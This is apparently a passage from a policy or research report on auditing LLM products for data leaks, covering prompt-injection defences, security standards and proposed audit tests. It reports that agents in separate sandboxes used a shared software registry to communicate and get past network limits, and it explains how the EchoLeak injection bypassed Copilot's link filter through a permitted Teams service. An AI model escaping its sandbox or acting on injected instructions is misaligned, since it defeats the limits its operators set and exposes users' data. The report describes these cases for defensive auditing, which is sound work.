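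For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the model should not be the only boundary, because permission to act would then depend on how the model interprets a text. Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that an injection can succeed without harming customers. Copilot's link filter and permitted domains were meant to prevent such harm, but EchoLeak got past both. Auditors therefore have to test deterministic rules too, because each rule guarantees only what it covers.

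David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion. Copilot would then lose access to internal files as soon as an outside email entered the prompt. An attacker using EchoLeak would have had nothing to steal, but Copilot could no longer answer questions that need both a customer's email and the company's own records, and answering such questions is much of its value.

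*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also answers the objection that a capable enough model will escape any restrictions. In one internal test, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software registry to communicate and get around network limits. The paper replies that the boundary must include shared services. EchoLeak supports this because it used a permitted Teams service, but it also shows how hard it is to find every such service in advance.

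One reason to harden the model as well is that permission checks cannot prevent every misuse of an action the application has to allow. If the claims assistant may email customers, a permission check cannot detect that an email contains the wrong person's diagnosis. *AgentSys* (2026) describes training methods that give the model separate slots for instructions and data and teach it to follow only the instruction slot.

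There is some evidence that training a model to resist prompt injections helps where controls outside the model don't. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, tested two system-level controls, CaMeL and Progent, on five models, after adapting both controls to agents that use a command line. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, while a model trained to resist injections did better than the same model without that training. *INFUSE* cautions that other versions of the controls might work better. Adding a system-level control therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though the result doesn't show that such controls fail in general.

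*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes designing the system and the model together. The system provides the "skeleton and backbone", and the model has to resist manipulation only in narrow tasks with structured input. At the insurer, a model with no file access could read the customer's letter and return a claim number, a date and an amount. Ordinary code would check the format of each, and the model that can open internal files would never see the letter. A hidden instruction in the letter could still produce a false amount, but it couldn't direct the second model to open another customer's records.

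An auditor can test the boundary and the model separately. To test the boundary, they replace the model with a script that does whatever an attacker would want, and record which data the script can reach and where it can send that data. To test the model, they put it back and count how often injected instructions succeed. If the script can send out private files, a low count in the second test only means that an attacker will need more attempts.

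## What security standards require and what they omit

Auditors need the company's cooperation to replace a model with a hostile script or read a provider's startup log. Companies seldom give outsiders that much access unless a law, a certification or an important customer requires an audit. Whoever writes the requirement largely decides what the auditor examines. By late 2026, standards bodies, industry groups and legislators had published or drafted about ten documents that could apply to an LLM product.

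Batzolis and colleagues divide the main governance texts into voluntary guidance, law, and standards a company can be certified against. They find that requirements to produce evidence concentrate on the stages where a company distributes and runs a system. That focus could help system-level audits, but their examples of evidence are documentation, logs and reports, all of which a company can produce without anyone testing whether one customer can reach another's data.

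### Guidance, certificates and contracts

The best-known guidance is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, which published the latest edition in August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, ahead of leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a model too much freedom to act). The other seven risks are supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, runaway resource use, misinformation, exposed hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings, and unsafe handling of model output. EchoLeak involved at least three of the ten.

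This ranking relied more on practitioners' judgment than on incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Judgment may be the better guide for leaks, since victims of a copied prompt or a timing attack usually don't notice the leak, so they don't report it. OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025, is closer to an audit manual, with test procedures for the application, model, infrastructure and data.

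In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, both unfinished. One will produce "overlays", which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, for particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists LLM assistants as a use case, but NIST has so far published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. NIST changed the title in October, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST says organizations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

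The other project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of goals for managing security risks, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft that December. Comments closed in January, and NIST's project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

ISO/IEC (2026) published standard 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on October 14. According to ISO27001security's review, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard is guidance, with about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. The review criticizes it for largely disregarding bugs, design flaws and insiders. That is a serious limitation for system-level audits, because Cloudflare's memory leak came from a bug and the marketplace sellers who read prompts were insiders.

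Companies can be certified to an older standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors check whether a company has a working system for managing AI, including processes for assessing risks, choosing suppliers and telling users about incidents. Certification doesn't mean that anyone tested whether one customer could read another's prompts.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, so the accountant will test cache isolation only if the company lists it. The company can also leave subcontractors' controls out of the report, which is called the carve-out method. A gateway could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that excludes every inference provider behind it.

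The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives, in July 2025. Companies can assess themselves against it or hire an auditor. It builds on the group's earlier matrix for cloud services, which required providers to isolate tenants from one another.

The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is more specific about testing. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Developers are required to put every system through a security assessment before release ("shall"), but using independent testers is only recommended ("should"), so a company can comply without them. The September 30, 2026 deadline for withdrawing conflicting standards applied to national standards bodies, not companies. ETSI was still developing the matching assessment method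 in January, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. Most chatbots fall outside it, and the insurer's claims assistant probably does too if it only answers questions about property damage. A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it must also have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

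These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties until December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the supporting standards before the duties apply.

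A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The first standard cited under the AI Act, in October, was EN 18286, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. But the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is expected to be published on January 12, 2027.

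In Germany, DIN (2026) took public comments on the draft until July 15, but some may not affect the first edition. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an emergency procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the enquiry, with comments then left for the next version. The European Ombudsman announced on November 27 that she had asked the Commission for more openness from the organizations writing the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

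The draft's clause on testing has headings for confidentiality tests, events that trigger a test, and acceptance criteria. The clause is about three pages long, and the acceptance criteria take up less than one, which leaves little room for sample sizes or error rates for each attack.

The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional security to other standards, which is a bigger problem for system-level audits. This division avoids duplication, but many leaks in LLM products involve both kinds of security. For example, a KV cache exists only because of the model, but it can leak data when the memory manager, which is ordinary software, fails to clear it. Two auditors working to separate standards could each reasonably leave that fault to the other.

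The table compares how much force these documents have and what kind of evidence they call for.

| Document | Binding | Who checks | Tests or processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Top 10 | No | Nobody | Lists risks and remedies |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | No | Whoever runs the tests | Tests |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | No, both unfinished | Nobody | Controls and goals |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | Nobody | Advice |
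| ISO/IEC 42001 | If a contract requires it | Certification bodies | Mainly processes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | If a contract requires it | No fixed checker | Requires testing but leaves the method open |
| AI Controls Matrix | If a contract requires it | The company or an outside auditor | Mainly controls |
| SOC 2 | If a contract requires it | An independent accountant | Tests controls the company chose |
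| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Usually the company that built the system, with regulators able to step in | Requires a result, and the draft standard adds testing |

### Seven leaks and four texts

The next table shows how seven types of leak are covered by the ETSI standard, the draft EN 18282, the OWASP categories and SP 800-53, the catalogue behind NIST's planned overlays. "Named" means that the text mentions the problem specifically, and "general" means that a broader clause could cover it. "Absent" means that no clause fits or, for the draft EN 18282, that no heading does. The table ignores the duty or goal to manage risks that every text includes, because it could cover anything.

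| Leak | ETSI EN 304 223 | Draft EN 18282 (CEN and CENELEC) | OWASP categories | SP 800-53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared caches | General: "mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API" | General: "disclosure of model input" | General: "sensitive information disclosure" | General: "information transfer via shared system resources" (SC-4) |
| Pooled gateway credentials | General: "due diligence assessment" of external providers | General: "disclosure of model input" | General: "supply chain risks" | General: security requirements for outside services (SA-9) |
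| Leftover memory | General: withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" | General: "disclosure of model input" | General: "sensitive information disclosure" | Named: data left by earlier users of a shared resource (SC-4) |
| Unfaithful ZDR | General: tell users how their data "will be used, accessed and stored" | Absent | General: "sensitive information disclosure" | General: security requirements for outside services (SA-9) |
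| Trackers | General: the same duty to tell users | Absent | General: "sensitive information disclosure" | General: control of information flows (AC-4) |
| Traffic analysis | Absent | General: attacks on "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces" | General: "sensitive information disclosure" | Named: "conceal or randomize communication patterns" (SC-8(4)) |
| Injected instructions | Named, but only in the introduction: "indirect prompt injection" | Named: "indirect prompt injection" | Named: "prompt injection" | General: checking of inputs (SI-10) |

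Most of the texts name only prompt injection. Only general clauses cover the other leaks, and these leave companies wide discretion. ETSI's clause on API attacks, for instance, gives only one example of a control, a limit on how fast customers can send requests. A provider could set such a limit, share its cache among all customers and still argue that it complies.

The duty to tell users about their data has a different weakness, because it doesn't require anyone to check that what users are told is true. The Chinese lab whose systems opened links from prompts marked zero data retention (ZDR) would still have passed a review of its privacy policy.

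The draft EN 18282 comes closest to naming the problem of shared caches. It defines "model input theft" as unauthorized access to, extraction of or disclosure of model input, which describes the result of a successful cache attack. But its definition of a confidentiality attack lists only training data, model parameters and proprietary system behaviour as examples of what an attacker might learn. A note classes model theft as a confidentiality attack, but no note does the same for model input theft. A tester could therefore conclude that the required confidentiality testing covers the developer's secrets but not those of users.

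Although SP 800-53 predates all LLM products, it has the closest controls for leftover memory and traffic analysis, and one for finding covert channels, including timing channels (SC-31). US federal agencies must apply the catalogue, but its standard selections of controls omit both SC-31 and the control on communication patterns. NIST could therefore fill much of the gap by including existing controls in its overlay for LLM assistants, with instructions for testing them on a cache or a streamed answer.

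Data protection law applies to any of the seven leaks that involves personal data. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to test their security measures regularly where appropriate to the risk, but doesn't specify which tests to run. The GDPR also doesn't protect a company's source code or contracts if they contain no personal data.

### Scope and disclosure

A better standard would begin with a complete list of the parts to examine. Moia and colleagues argue that a security assessment must consider weaknesses in every component of an LLM system. ETSI already requires an inventory of assets and their connections. A standard for LLM products could extend that inventory to every company that can read a prompt or an answer, including those that a provider or gateway hires.

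A gateway would then have to name the marketplace it forwards traffic to, and could no longer use the carve-out method to leave inference providers out of its audit. If it couldn't get evidence from one of them, that would have to appear in the report. Similarly, under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorization before using a subcontractor.

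Each provider should publish who can share a prompt cache, how long entries last and whether customers can opt out. It should publish these details for each API, because OpenAI's chat and embedding models had different levels of sharing in 2024. A gateway should publish the level of sharing among its own users, who may all share one account. Providers and gateways should also state whether customers can see cached-token counts, and whether one customer's hidden cache entries can serve another's requests, as in Isonomy.

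### Tests, sample sizes and error rates

The standard would also need to specify a minimum test for each leak. The following designs draw on the studies of each leak.

| Leak | Minimum test | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared caches and gateway credentials | 250 new prompts between two unrelated accounts on each route, with token counts and response times | Every hit between accounts, and the smallest leak the test would probably detect |
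| Leftover memory | Prompts just below and above the cache's capacity, on a test copy filled with canaries | Every answer that is neither correct nor a clear error |
| Unfaithful ZDR | About 3,000 canaries over a month, with as many again for comparison with ZDR off, and at least three months of monitoring | Each use of a canary, with its route and date |
| Trackers | Recorded website and app sessions, with cookies accepted and refused, plus a review of server-side forwarding | Every company that receives text, titles or links |
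| Traffic analysis | A newly trained classifier and thousands of background questions, some on similar subjects | False alarms and precision, with confidence limits |
| Injected instructions | A hostile script in place of the model, then varied injections against the real model | What data the script can send out, and how many injections work |

A cache should pass only if the audit finds no hits between accounts, because even Fahey's 4.8 percent hit rate at OpenAI was a real leak. By the same calculation as for canaries, an auditor needs 61 probes for a 95 percent chance of detecting a leak at that rate. With 250 probes and no hits, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the hit rate is below 1.2 percent. The report should include that upper limit, because otherwise readers can't tell whether "no sharing detected" is based on hundreds of requests or only four.

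Timing tests also need a limit on false accusations. Suppose a certification body tests 1,000 properly isolated APIs and investigates any result with a p-value below 0.01. About ten will fail by chance. If the body retests those ten with new prompts and accepts only p-values below 0.0001, the expected number of false findings is 0.001. Each company should see its first result only after the second test, so that it can't change the system in between.

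Requirements this specific have a precedent in PCI DSS, the standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses handling card data. It requires providers that host several customers to test the separation between those customers at least every six months. It also requires a list of all scripts on a payment page, with a written justification for each. A similar rule for chatbot pages would make developers justify giving an advertising script access to conversations.

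### Testing again after a change

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but doesn't define "major". Many changes that cause leaks look minor. Moving a timestamp to the end of a prompt can let customers share a cache, and restoring a previous number format can make the cache too small for the longest prompts.

A standard should therefore list the changes that trigger each test. A new serving engine, cache size or context limit would require the memory test, and a change to accounts, cache keys or routing would require the sharing test. New page scripts would require another browser recording. If a provider changed its padding, token batching or speculative decoding, the auditor would have to train a new traffic classifier. The auditor should repeat the ZDR test for every new subcontractor.

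Some leaks come from changes that the company doesn't know about, such as a break-in or a seller who starts logging, so regular tests are also necessary. ETSI (2026) has published a method for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, because "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient". A company could use it to run the sharing and browser tests automatically. But automating a weak test repeats its mistakes, so someone still has to plant a leak on purpose and check that the test detects it.

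### What auditors should be able to see

The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits by that customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Large cloud companies often offer certificates and SOC 2 reports first, but these help only if they cover the leak in question.

Under the AI Act, regulators can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Leaving source code until last makes sense, but auditors of whole systems should see the configuration much earlier, since a startup log would have been enough to expose Cloudflare's mismatch.

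An auditor should have ordinary accounts that the company can't recognize as the auditor's, the running configuration, the code that derives cache keys, the list of subcontractors and records of outgoing connections. The company should provide a test copy containing only invented data, so the audit doesn't expose users' conversations. Auditors also need control over the questions, which the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in lacked. A standard could let companies redact reports but require the auditor to list each redaction and the company's reason for it.

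### Reporting leaks

When a leak involves personal data, the GDPR as adopted in 2016 generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator. A company that processes data for a customer must tell that customer without undue delay. ETSI recommends supporting users during an incident but sets no deadline.

A standard for LLM products could separate the warning about a leak from the technical explanation. Affected customers would get a private notice within days, covering the dates, the models, the kind of data and whether zero data retention (ZDR) requests were involved. The technical explanation could wait until other companies had installed a fix. Each company would also have to pass the notice on, from provider to gateway to developer to user.

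Researchers who report a leak also need companies to respond by a deadline. ETSI requires companies to publish a policy for receiving such reports, but a company can publish one and still not answer a report. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's finding in 2025, and *KeyPooling* reproduced the leak nine months later. A standard could require a decision within 30 days and a public explanation if the leak is still open after 90.

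### Cost, trade secrets and checklists

The outside tests are cheap, at least for an inexpensive model, although cost is a common objection to detailed audits. At the prices in the earlier examples, a full timing test, ten long prompts and 3,000 canaries would together cost about $18 at most. For a model priced at $5 per million tokens, the timing test alone would cost up to $169.

Staff time costs far more, especially for reviewing code, and a small developer can't inspect OpenAI's machines. A standard should therefore require the provider to pay for one audit of its own systems and give the results to all its customers. The developer would then test only what it adds, such as page scripts, document permissions and customer identifiers. The requirements could also increase with the number of users and the sensitivity of their data.

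Companies may also object that audits reveal trade secrets. Most of what customers need to know isn't secret, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic already publish who can share their caches. But an attacker who knew how many guesses trigger Mirage's delay could stay just below that number. The auditor could see such details and publish only how much information leaked in the test. The AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring authorities to keep source code and trade secrets confidential.

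The objection about checklists is harder to answer, because a company can design its system to pass a public test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a provider could likewise isolate only prompts made of random letters. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts, with realistic and varied prompts, would make this harder, and inspecting the code could reveal it.

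Even an honest company can pass every listed test and still have a leak that nobody foresaw when the standard was written. A checklist based on the published research of 2024 would probably have included shared caches, but not SGLang's placeholder bug. Auditors should therefore spend part of their time tracing data through the system without a set list of tests. This makes audits harder to compare, but that is acceptable if the fixed tests stay the same for everyone.

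### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside researchers discovered many of the known leaks, but their methods can conflict with terms of service, which often forbid customers to reverse engineer a service or get around its limits. For example, Gu and colleagues' inference about the design of an OpenAI model might count as reverse engineering. A provider could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

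Security researchers in the United States face less danger from criminal law than they used to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorization, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to information doesn't violate the act merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Portugal went further in late 2025 and exempted such research from punishment in its law, under conditions that include reporting the flaw promptly and causing no unnecessary harm.

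A standard could require certified companies to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers, with conditions that depend on the test. Checking for cache hits between one's own accounts, or planting canaries, doesn't expose anyone else's data and should need no permission. Anyone running a memory test on a live service should have to stop at the first suspicious answer, report it and delete the data. Filling a provider's queue or clearing its cache can slow the service for other customers, so those tests should be run on a separate copy of the service.

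Registering testers in advance would prevent automatic suspensions, but it would also let the company treat their accounts differently. A tester could instead give the account names to a neutral third party before starting, and reveal them only if the company objects.

The promise also has to cover subcontractors. Prompts that a researcher sends through a gateway may reach a dozen companies, and the gateway can't waive the others' right to sue. But it can require them to make the same promise before it does business with them, much as OpenRouter now requires providers to pass a check before it restores their ZDR status.
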